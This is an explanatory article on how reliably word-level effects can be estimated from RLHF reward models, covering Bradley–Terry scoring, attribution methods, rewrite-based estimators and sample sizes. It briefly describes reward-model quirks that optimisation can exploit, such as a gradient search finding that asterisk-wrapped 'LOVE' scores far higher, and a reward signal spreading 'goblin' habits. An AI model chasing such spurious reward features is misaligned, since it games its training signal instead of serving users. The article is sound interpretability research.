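# How reliable are word-level effects estimated from reward models trained on small, noisy human preference data?

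## What does it mean to say that raters reward a word?

A reward model is a language model that developers have fine-tuned on human choices between pairs of responses, so that it gives any response a single score. The score stands in for human judgement, which is too slow and too expensive to collect for everything a chatbot writes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual name for the whole procedure, developers then train the chatbot to produce responses that score well. Whatever raises the score therefore tends to turn up in the chatbot's writing, and researchers have begun to probe reward models to find out what does raise it, down to single words. (Strictly, down to tokens, the units of text that a language model reads, each a word or a part of one.)

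People tend to repeat these findings in short statements such as "raters reward this word". Such a statement could be a claim about one trained model, the training procedure or people, and good evidence for one of these claims may be poor evidence for another.

Interest in whether raters reward particular words comes partly from the odd vocabulary of chatbots. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, considered the hypothesis that human evaluators prefer answers that contain certain words. "Delve" has since faded. An updated version of *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) puts GPT-5's odds of using it in revised scientific abstracts at roughly 0.7 times the human baseline. But according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company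 traced the habit to a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, that signal favoured outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" over outputs for the same problem without them. OpenAI does not state whether raters' choices had any part in the signal, so the case shows that a reward can produce a word habit, but not whether raters preferred the word.

The other use is to find unintended preferences in the feedback data. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, in a reward model with about seven billion parameters, web addresses lowered the score, while adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a plain answer about the capital of France raised it. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open-source reward models score every possible one-token answer to a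 question about the greatest thing ever. They found that the models systematically devalued references to some identity groups, possibly as a side effect of training against harmful content.

### From a choice to a score

Reward models are trained on preference labels, each of which records one rater's choice between two responses to the same prompt. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT and had them rank four to nine responses to each prompt, which gave between six and 36 pairs per prompt. Other developers ask raters to choose between two responses, sometimes on a graded scale. Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF that almost everyone ends up training on pairs reduced to "chosen" and "rejected". The reduced data don't distinguish a strong preference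 from a near coin-toss.

To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response has a score *r*, and that the chance of a rater choosing response A over response B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r(A)-r(B)))}$$

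The chance of choosing A is 50% when the scores are equal, about 73% when A is one unit ahead, and about 88% when A is two units ahead. Solving the formula for the score gap gives the log-odds of choosing A, which is the logarithm of P/(1−P) and is measured in logits.

Nobody observes the scores, so the reward model has to learn them. Developers start from a base model, a pretrained language model whose last layer turns an internal representation of the text into probabilities for the next token. They remove that layer and put in one that outputs a single number. Then they adjust the parameters to make the following loss as small as possible on average over the labels, where σ is the function in the formula above:

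$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen})-r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

The loss for a label is 0.69 if the model scores both responses the same, 0.13 if it scores the chosen response two logits higher, and 2.13 if it scores the chosen response two logits lower. Each training step adjusts the scores to lower the loss, and the adjustment is largest when the model strongly favors the rejected response.

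Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, point out that if the internal representation is fixed, fitting the reward model is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the representations of two responses. If the representation were a list of word counts, the regression would have one coefficient per word, and the coefficient of "delve" would be the effect of "delve". The actual representation is a list of several thousand numbers (4,096 for a LLaMA model with seven billion parameters), none of which need correspond to any word, and training usually changes the representation as well. A researcher therefore cannot read a word's effect off the parameters, and has to estimate it by comparing scores across texts or by some other method of attribution, meaning one that assigns each token a number as its share of the score.

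The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves every predicted choice the same. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that their contractors' demonstration answers averaged zero, but any other level would have fitted the labels equally well. The reward model in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* gave the answer "I don't know" a score of −7.19, which is informative only when compared with the score of another answer to the same question. Word effects don't depend on the arbitrary level because each is the score with the word minus the score without it, for the same prompt.

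Near an even split, a gap of 0.1 logit raises the chance of being chosen by about 2.5 percentage points, from 50% to 52.5%, because the curve in the Bradley–Terry formula has a slope of P(1−P), which is one quarter at 50%. If a response already wins 90% of the time, another 0.1 logit adds only about 0.9 points. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) found that raters chose texts rich in typical chatbot words 52.4% of the time. That is an effect of just under 0.1 logit for all such words in an abstract combined.

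One model that Christian and colleagues tested scored "LOVE" at 4.56 and "love" at 4.34. Taken at face value, the gap of 0.22 logit predicts that raters would pick "LOVE" over "love" about 55% of the time, but the two scores can't establish whether they actually would.

### Three target quantities

A token-level effect is the change in score, or in the chance of being chosen, that comes from a token's presence with the rest of the text unchanged. A commenter on the sparse-autoencoder experiments counted web addresses in the training data, a public set of preference labels from Anthropic. The string "https://" occurred only in the preferred response in 199 examples and only in the rejected one in 940. As log-odds that is about −1.6, a very large effect for a few characters. But the count doesn't hold the rest of the text unchanged. Responses with links may differ from their rivals in other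 ways (some of the links may be invented, for example), and the count attributes all of those differences to the link. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem for reward models. If the negative texts in a test set also have more typos, comparing average scores for negative and positive texts can show a large effect of sentiment even when sentiment doesn't affect the model's scores.

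Even when that condition is met, we still have to decide whose response to the word we mean. That decision determines the target quantity, which is what an estimate is meant to measure.

One candidate is the word's effect on the score of a single trained model. Reber and colleagues define such an effect as the score with the attribute minus the score without it, averaged over prompts and responses. This is the right target for someone who is about to train a chatbot against that model and wants to know what the chatbot will learn to do. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, call this model audit and complain that researchers often conflate it with using a model to learn about the world.

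A researcher may instead want to describe the training procedure by averaging the effect over all the models it could have produced. A different batch of labels, or a different seed (the number that fixes the random choices in one training run), would have yielded a different model. In *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, Golchian and Wright (2025) write this average as an expected value over the distribution of models that a learning process generates, and distinguish it from the explanation of any one fixed model.

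The phrase can also refer to the word's effect on the choices of a population of raters. This definition doesn't involve a model, but it does require specifying the population, which takes some care. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their contractors were not the people who wrote the prompts and might have misjudged what those people wanted. Liu and colleagues treat the choice between an average preference, a subgroup's preference and an individual's as one to make before any estimation.

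An invented example shows how far the three can come apart. Take two answers to a nervous walker:

- "The bridge is actually safe to cross."
- "The bridge is safe to cross."

Suppose raters who see this pair find "actually" faintly condescending, and 47% choose the sentence that has it. Suppose also that in the training labels, the word mostly occurred in responses that raters liked because they corrected a user's mistake. Models trained on such labels will tend to assign some of the reward for the correction to the word. Finally, suppose one model was trained on an unusual batch of labels with an unusual seed.

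| Target quantity | Effect of "actually" (logits) | Equivalent share choosing the sentence with "actually" |
|---|---|---|
| One trained model's score | −0.10 | 47.5% |
| Average over models from the same procedure | +0.06 | 51.5% |
| Choices of the population of raters | −0.12 | 47.0% |

Someone who probed only this model would conclude that raters dislike "actually", and would be right only because two errors nearly cancel. The procedure's estimate averages 0.18 above the human value, and this model's estimate is 0.16 below that average. Someone who retrained with another seed might well get +0.2 and conclude that raters like the word.

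### Bias, variance and intervals

In the bridge example, the gap of 0.18 between the procedure's average and the raters is bias, an error that remains when the procedure is repeated. The scatter of individual models around their average is variance. Golchian and Wright give the standard relation, in which the expected squared error of an explanation equals the squared bias plus the variance. Averaging over a thousand retrained models would therefore estimate the +0.06 very precisely, but it would still be opposite in sign to the raters' preference.

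The standard error expresses variance in the units of the estimate, as the typical distance the estimate would move from one repetition of the study to the next. A 95% interval usually extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. An estimated effect of 0.10 logit with a standard error of 0.04 therefore has an interval from 0.02 to 0.18, or a 50.5% to 54.5% chance of being chosen. The 95% is how often intervals built this way should contain the true value over many repetitions of the study, provided the assumptions behind them hold.

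The meaning of an interval depends on what counts as a repetition. For one trained model and one pair of sentences, no repetition is needed because subtracting one score from the other gives the exact answer. For one model's average effect over many texts, a repetition means drawing new texts, and with thousands of them the interval can become very narrow. An interval for the procedure's average must also allow for new labels and new training runs. Freiesleben and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small neural network that predicts Portuguese students' mathematics grades. They computed one band that covered only the uncertainty from finite evaluation data and another that also covered the model's own error, and concluded that the model accounted for most of the uncertainty. Even the wider band supports conclusions about the real world only if the learning algorithm is unbiased,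 an assumption they call strong and untestable. This is a problem for claims about raters, because a narrow interval around one model's behaviour is easy to get and can easily be mistaken for knowledge about people.

Word effects estimated from reward models have four main sources of error. First, different attribution methods can give the same word different effects in the same model. Second, the number of labels is limited, and most words occur in few informative pairs, which are comparisons where only one response contains the word. Third, raters disagree, and the contractors who labeled data for InstructGPT made the same choice only about 73% of the time. Fourth, retraining on the same labels with a new seed produces a model with somewhat different word effects.

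## How is a word's effect computed from a reward model?

The methods in this section all query one trained reward model, so they describe that model's behaviour, not the average over retrained models or what people prefer. Even for a single model, two methods can give the same word quite different effects because they compute different quantities.

An invented example helps to show this. A tourist asks how to cross a rope bridge, and a reward model scores four possible answers:

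| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| "Cross slowly and keep left." | 0.0 |
| "Please cross slowly and keep left." | 1.0 |
| "Cross slowly and kindly keep left." | 1.0 |
| "Please cross slowly and kindly keep left." | 1.2 |

In this model, one polite word raises the reward a lot and a second adds little, so the effect of "kindly" in the last answer depends on whether we count it as the first polite word or the second.

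### Removing or replacing the word

The most direct method is to delete the word and score the response again:

$$\text{effect of word } i = r(\text{response}) - r(\text{response without word } i)$$

For "kindly" this gives 1.2 − 1.0 = 0.2 logit, so the answer with "kindly" has a 55% chance of being chosen over the same answer without it. Adding "kindly" to the plain answer raises the score by 1 logit, which corresponds to a 73% chance. Both numbers are exact, and they differ because a word's effect depends on the words around it. A single figure for "kindly" has to be an average over many responses, and it depends on which responses the researcher includes.

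A writer can drop "kindly" without breaking the sentence, but deleting "delve" from "We will delve into the results" leaves "We will into the results". Any fall in the score then reflects both the loss of "delve" and the broken grammar. Raters compare few sentences like that, so their labels hardly constrain how the model scores them. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, reject random replacement of characters, tokens or words for a similar reason, because an altered response should still be grammatical and make sense. Replacing "delve" with "look" keeps the grammar but measures the effect of "delve" relative to "look", and replacing it with "dig" might give a different number.

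A researcher can also put a neutral filler where the word was, which keeps the length of the response unchanged. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026) do this in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*. Their method works on process reward models, which score each step of a piece of reasoning (usually mathematics) for correctness, where the reward models discussed so far score a whole response for preference. They swap a token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token at the model's input, for that of a "null" token:

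$$I_i = r(E) - r(E_{i\leftarrow\varnothing})$$

Here *E* stands for the embeddings of the whole text, and the arrow marks the swap of token *i* for the null token.

It isn't obvious what should count as neutral, and the choice affects the results. Wu and colleagues tried four null tokens and used the token scores from each as rewards to train a seven-billion-parameter language model on mathematics. The padding token, which almost never occurs inside a response, led to an average accuracy of 53.8% on seven benchmarks. The average embedding of the vocabulary led to 52.5%, an embedding of all zeros to 51.4%, and the token that marks the end of a response to 50.3%. Training on step scores without dividing them among tokens reached 50.6%, so token scores gave no benefit when the end-of-response token was the null token. Wu and colleagues' explanation is that this token is itself evidence about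 whether a response is complete, so inserting it adds information when the aim was to remove it.

### The gradient shortcut

Replacing every token of a 500-token response, one at a time, takes 500 extra runs of the reward model. Wu and colleagues avoid this with a first-order approximation:

$$I_i \approx \nabla_{e_i} r(E)\cdot(e_i - e_\varnothing)$$

The gradient ∇ is a list of slopes, one for each number in the token's embedding. Each slope is the rate at which the score changes as that number changes. Multiplying each slope by the difference between the actual token's number and the null token's, then adding the results, gives the change in score from the null token to the actual token if the score changes linearly between them. One forward and one backward pass through the model compute the slopes for all tokens at once.

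The score need not follow a straight line, however, and when it curves, the approximation can give an effect the wrong sign. Suppose each polite word in the bridge example has a dial that runs from 0 (the null token) to 1 (the word itself), and the score is 1.4*s* − 0.4*s*², where *s* is the sum of the two dials. This matches the table's scores of 0 with neither word, 1.0 with one and 1.2 with both. The slope is 1.4 − 0.8*s*, which is −0.2 at *s* = 2. The approximation therefore gives "kindly" an effect of −0.2, but replacing the word in full gives +0.2. The sign is wrong because the curve peaks at *s* = 1.75 and is falling by the time both words are fully present. No text corresponds to a dial setting between 0 and 1, so this peak would not appear in the model's scores for real sentences.

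How often this happens in real reward models has to be measured. Wu and colleagues call the gradient-based scores potentially noisy, and they judge the method by the accuracy of the language models trained with it. Average accuracy on the seven benchmarks rose from 48.0% with a reward only for correct final answers to 53.8% with token rewards added. This is good evidence that the scores are useful in training, but it doesn't show how closely they match the results of exact replacement.

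The reward that finally goes to a token isn't an effect either. Wu and colleagues drop the sign of each token's influence and use only its size:

$$\text{token reward}_i = R_s + \eta\, w_i R_s, \qquad w_i = \frac{|I_i|}{\sum_j |I_j|}$$

*R*ₛ is the score of the reasoning step, and η, set to 0.5, controls how much of it depends on the individual token. For example, if a step scores 0.8 and its three tokens have influences of +0.3, −0.1 and +0.1, their weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and their rewards are 1.04, 0.88 and 0.88. The second token lowered the score and the third raised it by the same amount, but they get the same reward because the weights ignore sign. A version that kept the signs did worse (52.6% against 53.8%). Wu and colleagues suggest this may be because positive and negative terms don't balance within a step, but errors in the signs could also explain it. Either way, the influences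 *I* are a better guide to which words a model rewards than the final token rewards, because they keep the signs.

### Dividing the score among the words

Other methods start from the total score and divide it up, so that every word gets a share and the shares add up to something meaningful. Integrated gradients does this by following the slope along the whole path from a baseline, such as a text made of null tokens, to the actual text:

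$$\phi_i = (e_i - b_i)\cdot\int_0^1 \nabla_{e_i}\, r\big(b+\alpha(e-b)\big)\,d\alpha$$

where *b* is the baseline and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real text. In the bridge example both dials turn together from 0 to 1, the slope falls steadily from 1.4 to −0.2, and its average is 0.6. "Please" and "kindly" therefore get 0.6 each, which adds up to the 1.2 that separates the fully polite answer from the plain one. Because it uses the whole path, the method doesn't mistake the slope at the end for the slope everywhere. But most of the path runs through blends of embeddings that are not text.

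Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, need only scores of actual inputs. Imagine adding the tokens of a response one at a time in random order and noting how much the score changes when "kindly" goes in. Its Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq P\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

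*P* is the set of all *N* tokens, *S* is a set of tokens already in place, and *v*(*S*) is the score with only those tokens present. If we hold the rest of the bridge sentence fixed and let only the two polite words come and go, there are two orders. "Kindly" adds 1.0 if it goes in first and 0.2 if it goes in after "please", and the average is again 0.6. (The agreement with integrated gradients comes from the symmetry of the example and isn't general.)

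The number of token combinations to score doubles with each added token. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) illustrates the calculation with the response "I like apples". The Shapley value of "I" is a weighted average of its effect on the score in four situations, where the other words present are none, "like", "apples" or both, with weights of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. Three tokens need eight scores, and twenty would need over a million. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), whose method *SCAR* uses Shapley values to reward a chatbot during training, therefore use phrases or whole sentences as the units for long responses, so the result no longer measures the effect of a word. They also compute Owen values, a variant that varies the units within one group individually and includes or excludes every other group as a block. Cao and colleagues call this an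 approximation of the Shapley value, whereas *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* describes the result as provably the same. In general it is an approximation, because the two values are equal only for particular groupings or patterns of scores.

Computing Shapley values also requires choosing what text to give the reward model when most of the response is missing. Cao and colleagues say the ideal would be to keep the chosen units, have the chatbot write the rest many times, and average the scores. In practice, they fill the gaps with empty spaces. Much of a word's Shapley value then comes from scores of text with gaps in it, which is the same problem as with deletion, but on a larger scale.

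They also define the value of the empty response as zero, although the level of a reward model's scores is arbitrary. The step from the empty response to the first unit has a weight of 1/*N* in the formula, so adding 5 to all the model's scores while the empty response stays at zero adds 5/*N* to the value of every unit. With two units, the 0.6 for "kindly" would become 3.1. This shift doesn't affect the differences between words in one response, but it can change the sign of a single value. Measuring from a baseline that the model has scored, as integrated gradients does, avoids the problem.

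The cheapest way to divide a score uses the attention weights, the numbers that set how much a language model draws on each earlier token when it computes its output. In *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) take the weights from the last layer of the reward model, average them over the layer's parallel attention heads, rescale them to add up to one over the response, and multiply by the score:

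$$\text{credit}_i = \alpha_i \times r(\text{response})$$

If a response scores 1.2 and "kindly" gets a tenth of the attention, the word's credit is 0.12. Subtracting 3 from all the model's scores changes the response's score to −1.8 and the credit for "kindly" to −0.18. Since attention weights can't be negative, all words in a response get credit of the same sign, so the method can't show that a good answer contains a harmful word. Cao and colleagues also make this objection, and add that attention was never designed to assign credit and that much of the processing happens before the last layer.

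Chan and colleagues prove that a chatbot that is optimal under the redistributed reward is also optimal under the original one. They do this by writing the extra rewards as differences of a running total. The proof only requires that attention give each token a weight, so it would also hold for arbitrary weights. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that the weights measure the tokens' effects.

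All of these numbers describe "kindly" in the same sentence and the same model:

| Method | Result for "kindly" | What the number is |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | +0.2 | Loss in score when "kindly" goes and "please" stays |
| Insertion into the plain answer | +1.0 | Gain in score when no other polite word is present |
| First-order approximation | −0.2 | Slope at the full sentence, extended to the null token |
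| Integrated gradients | +0.6 | Average slope on the way from the baseline |
| Shapley value | +0.6 | Average gain over all orders of adding words |
| Attention share | +0.12 | Part of the score in proportion to attention |

The −0.2 is the only value that is wrong in the ordinary sense, because it is meant to approximate the +0.2 from replacement. But someone who reads the Shapley value as the effect of cutting the word is off by 0.4 logit, and more texts, labels or raters won't reduce that error.

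### Limits on what attributions can establish

A Shapley value may not indicate whether a word helps or hurts in a given sentence. Suppose another model scores the plain answer 0, either polite word alone 1.5, and both together 1.2. "Kindly" adds 1.5 if it goes in first and −0.3 if it goes in second, so its Shapley value is still 0.6. Yet cutting "kindly" from the full sentence raises the score by 0.3. It is impossible to tell from the Shapley value alone which of the two models produced it.

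Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) generalize this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They consider methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the attributions sum to the difference between the model's output and its output at the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of separate functions of the features, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used family of Shapley methods, have both properties. Suppose a user sees only the attributions and has to decide between two accounts of the model near a given input, such as whether raising a feature raises or lowers the output. For models about as flexible as ordinary neural networks, no decision rule is guaranteed to beat random guessing, because the attributions also depend on the model's behaviour far away, near the baseline.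 Two models can differ completely near the input and still have identical attributions if differences elsewhere compensate.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to words because it assumes features that vary continuously. Bilodeau and colleagues say that the argument extends to discrete features with more than a few values, but a word that is either present or absent has only two. The invented model above shows that the same failure can occur with two values, but not that it is common.

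Bilodeau and colleagues also find that attribution methods can fail even when they aren't required to work for all possible models. The methods can still fail in a calculation that averages over randomly drawn polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard datasets. Those datasets contain tables and images, so the experiments don't show how often attributions mislead on reward models and text. The paper also lists cases where attribution is safe. Most methods get the right answer for linear models, and the plain gradient does for infinitesimally small changes. Neither case helps much here, since reward models aren't linear and exchanging one word for another is not a small change.

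As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose deciding exactly which change is of interest, making it, and running the model as many times as needed. For a word, this means going back to comparing texts with and without it. Attributions can still help pick out, from thousands of words, the few worth comparing this way.

### The word as a whole answer

Christian and colleagues avoided the problem of context by scoring one-token answers, which contain no other words that could affect the score. They asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and computed *r*(question, token) for every possible token, then sorted the scores from highest to lowest. There were about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma, including word fragments, computer code, emoji and different kinds of blank space.

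Within one model the results are exact, and nobody has to choose a baseline or a null token. In a model with three billion parameters, "freedom" scored 3.36 and "love" 2.28. The gap of 1.08 logits corresponds to a predicted 75% of choices for "freedom". The search can also turn up words that no researcher would have thought to test, such as "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realization that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own, which came near the top in another model. (Rankings differed a good deal between models, which bears on whether an estimate would survive retraining.)

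The method measures how well a word answers one particular question. When Christian and colleagues asked for the worst thing ever instead of the greatest, negative words tended to score higher. The ranking did not simply reverse, since "sonder" and non-committal answers like "depends" scored well on both questions, and many tokens scored badly on both. Because a word's score can change this much with the question, it isn't a fixed property of the word that carries over into the middle of a paragraph. Even if "freedom" scores well as the greatest thing ever, that doesn't show whether the model would reward the word in advice about tax returns.

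Adding even a few tokens to a one-token answer can change its score a lot. A vocabulary of 256,000 tokens allows about 65 billion two-token answers, too many to score, so Christian and colleagues searched longer answers by starting from a string of tokens and repeatedly swapping tokens, using the gradient to suggest which swaps to try. In the model that had scored "LOVE" at 4.56, the search found that the same word between pairs of asterisks scored 9.05. The model has probably extrapolated to a kind of answer on which it had little or no data, since the gap, taken literally, would mean that 99% of raters prefer the version with asterisks. Christian and colleagues acknowledge that using single-token answers strongly limits interpretation, and that it is unclear how such patterns carry over to a chatbot trained with the model.

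### Rewriting the whole response

A researcher can measure the effect of a word or style in natural text by asking a language model to rewrite the response and comparing the reward model's scores before and after. Jiang and colleagues use this method to explain why a reward model scores one response above another. They list 15 attributes, such as helpfulness, clarity and verbosity. For each attribute, GPT-4o picks out the relevant words in the two responses, then edits around them to make the preferred response worse or the rejected one better. An edit is called a counterfactual if it reverses which response scores higher, and a semifactual if it doesn't. In their example, a student asks how to pass a chemistry exam, and "Revise bonding types and practise with a friend" scores higher than a vague suggestion to read a book. Replacing "bonding types" with "some things" lowers the first response's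 score, but it still scores higher than the second. Replacing "practise with" with "copy from" lowers it enough to reverse the order.

Averaging this over many comparisons gives each attribute a preference flip rate, the share of comparisons in which the edit reverses the preference. This rate depends partly on how close the original comparisons were, so it isn't a token-level effect. Suppose an edit lowers a response's score from 2.0 to 1.7. The preference flips if the rival scored 1.8 but not if it scored 1.5, although the edit's effect is 0.3 in both cases. Flip rates also depend on the edits being large enough. Jiang and colleagues found counterfactuals for both responses in 80% of comparisons in a dataset of helpful dialogue, but in only 33% in HelpSteer2, where responses are much longer.

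One result suggests that the method detects real effects. Of three small reward models, the only one trained on a dataset about harmless behaviour was also the one whose preferences on that dataset were most sensitive to edits that made a preferred response harmful. The method's weakness is that a rewrite can change more than intended. If GPT-4o also fixes spelling or smooths the prose while editing for clarity, the change in score includes the effect of those fixes.

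Reber and colleagues designed RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator) to deal with this problem. Let *W* be 1 if a response has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't, and let Re(*y*, *w*) be the response *y* rewritten to have *W* = *w*. They compare three estimators of the attribute's average effect on a given reward model's score.

The naive estimator involves no rewriting. It is the average score of the responses that have the attribute minus the average score of those that don't:

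$$\hat\tau_{\text{naive}} = \text{mean}\big[r(y)\mid W=1\big]-\text{mean}\big[r(y)\mid W=0\big]$$

The single-rewrite estimator compares each response with its own rewrite and averages the differences:

$$r(y)-r(\text{Re}(y,0)) \ \text{ if } W=1, \qquad r(\text{Re}(y,1))-r(y) \ \text{ if } W=0$$

The double-rewrite estimator, which is RATE itself, never uses the score of the original. It compares the rewrite with a rewrite of the rewrite:

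$$r(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1))-r(\text{Re}(y,0)) \ \text{ if } W=1$$

$$r(\text{Re}(y,1))-r(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,1),0)) \ \text{ if } W=0$$

The idea is that both texts in the comparison have now been through the rewriter, so its habits affect both scores and cancel.

Reber and colleagues tested this on an attribute that should have no effect at all, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did, and scored the reviews with a public reward model called FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1. GPT-4o, their rewriter, corrects typos without being told to. They print two reviews with their scores. The one that starts with a vowel and has typos scored −7.6 in the original, −5.6 after one rewrite and −5.6 after two. The one that starts with a consonant and has no typos scored −5.2, −5.2 and −5.1. From these six numbers we can work out all three estimates:

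| Estimator | Review with typos | Review without typos | Estimated effect of the vowel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | | | −7.6 − (−5.2) = −2.4 |
| Single rewrite | −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0 | −5.2 − (−5.2) = 0.0 | −1.0 |
| Double rewrite | −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0.0 | −5.2 − (−5.1) = −0.1 | −0.05 |

The full experiment had the same result. As Reber and colleagues raised the share of words with typos, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

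The cancellation depends on two assumptions. One is that the rewriter's unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, so that GPT-4o is no likelier to fix typos when it adds an attribute than when it removes one. The other is that the score is a sum of two parts, one for the attribute together with everything the rewriter leaves alone, and one for whatever it may change by accident. Under both, the expected difference for a response is

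$$\big[r_W(1)+\mathbb{E}\,r_\xi\big]-\big[r_W(0)+\mathbb{E}\,r_\xi\big]=r_W(1)-r_W(0)$$

where *r*_ξ is the part of the score that comes from accidental changes. Its expected value is the same on both sides and drops out. Reber and colleagues prove that the estimator is then unbiased and that its error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. They present these as sufficient conditions, which show that the approach can work. Whether they hold for a given word is another matter. The sum would fail if, say, typos cost more in a formal answer than in a casual one and the attribute was formality.

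A second test with a nearly known answer replaced the reward model with DistilBERT, a small language model trained to classify the sentiment of a text, whose output should hardly depend on length. The test used samples of film reviews with an increasingly strong correlation between length and positive sentiment, as the share of positive reviews that were long rose from 50% to 100%. (The paper gives the sample size as 9,374, but the counts in its appendix, which exclude texts too long for the classifier, add up to about 9,148.) The naive estimate of the effect of length rose steeply with this artificial correlation. Both rewriting methods stayed near zero, though the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards and RATE's did not. A single rewrite would have done nearly as well as RATE here, presumably because the rewriter's side effects change a sentiment classifier's output less than typos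 change a reward model's.

Reber and colleagues then applied the naive estimator and RATE to several leading reward models. The naive estimates were much larger than RATE's for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mostly an artefact of naive evaluation, because long answers tend to be better in other ways too, and a comparison of averages counts those advantages as an effect of length. This conclusion depends on what GPT-4o does when told to make an answer longer and change nothing else. If it mainly adds padding, RATE's small estimate is for padding, and a longer answer with more content could still gain more. Reber and colleagues note that different instructions change the attribute being measured.

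Whether a double rewrite is worthwhile for a single word depends on the word. A script can remove "actually" from a sentence without changing anything else, so there are no accidental changes to cancel. "Delve" needs a substitute and perhaps a new construction, so the rewriter's habits can introduce other changes. The effect also depends on which responses are rewritten. Reber and colleagues found that the effect of removing an attribute from responses that have it can differ substantially from the effect of adding it to responses that don't. Writers use "delve" where it fits, so removing it there may lower the reward more than adding it elsewhere would raise it. Some insertions make no sense. When told to give a neutral question about folding clothes a negative tone, GPT-4o described the clothes as "annoyingly the same size".

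RATE computes its 95% intervals from the variation between examples, using a normal approximation, and holds the reward model, the rewriter and the rewriter's instructions fixed. Reber and colleagues used other developers' reward models without retraining them, so the intervals account for a different sample of texts but not for different preference labels or a different training seed.

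## How many comparisons does it take to detect a word's effect?

A Bradley–Terry regression in which each word has its own coefficient is simpler than a neural network, and it shows how much the preference labels alone limit what anyone can learn about a word. A single word changes raters' choices so little that detecting the change takes thousands of comparisons, and most comparisons in a preference dataset don't count towards that total.

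### The standard error of one coefficient

In such a regression, response A's score minus response B's includes a term *bx*, where *b* is the word's effect in logits and *x* is 1 if only A contains the word, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise. The rater's choice gives direct information about *b* only when exactly one response contains the word.

Each informative pair adds *P*(1−*P*) to the information about *b*, where *P* is the chance that the rater chooses A, and the standard error is one over the square root of the total. Near an even split every pair adds a quarter, so *m* independent informative pairs give

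$$\text{SE}(b)\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{m/4}}=\frac{2}{\sqrt m}$$

The share of choices that go to the response with the word gives the same answer. Its standard error is 0.5/√*m*, where *m* is the number of informative pairs. With 400 informative pairs, that is 2.5 percentage points, which corresponds to 0.1 logit.

That is close to the best case. If one response is so much better for other reasons that raters choose it 90% of the time, the pair adds only 0.09 to the information, and it takes 2.8 such pairs to replace one evenly matched pair. The standard error also grows when the word tends to occur together with other features in the regression:

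$$\text{SE}(b)\approx\frac{2}{\sqrt{m\,(1-R^2)}}$$

*R*² is the share of the variation in *x* that the other features account for. If "delve" and "intricate" each separate the same number of pairs, and 90% of those pairs are shared, with both words in the same response, *R*² is 0.81. "Delve" then needs 5.3 times as many informative pairs for the same precision, because only pairs with one word and not the other help distinguish the two effects. Adjusting for length reduces precision only slightly, because length varies in nearly every pair and the rest of the data determine its effect. This holds as long as length matters equally with and without the word.

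Dropping "intricate" from the regression would bring the standard error back down, but the coefficient of "delve" would then include most of the effect of "intricate". A confounded estimate can be very precise, as the one for "https://" in Anthropic's preference data is. The string separated 1,139 pairs, so its log-odds of −1.6 has a standard error of only about 0.08. More data of the same kind would shrink the standard error further without reducing the confounding.

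### From standard error to sample size

A study's power is the probability that it produces a statistically significant estimate if the true effect has some assumed size. At the conventional 5% level, an estimate is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, note that public health research normally requires 80% power, which a study has if the true effect is 2.8 standard errors from zero.

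The preference of 52.4% that Juzek and Ward found for texts rich in chatbot words is a reasonable size to plan for. A 2.4-point effect is 2.8 standard errors from zero when

$$0.024 = 2.8\times\frac{0.5}{\sqrt m}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m\approx 3{,}400$$

These comparisons have to be independent judgements of informative pairs. If the word separates only 1% of the pairs in a dataset, the dataset needs about 340,000 comparisons.

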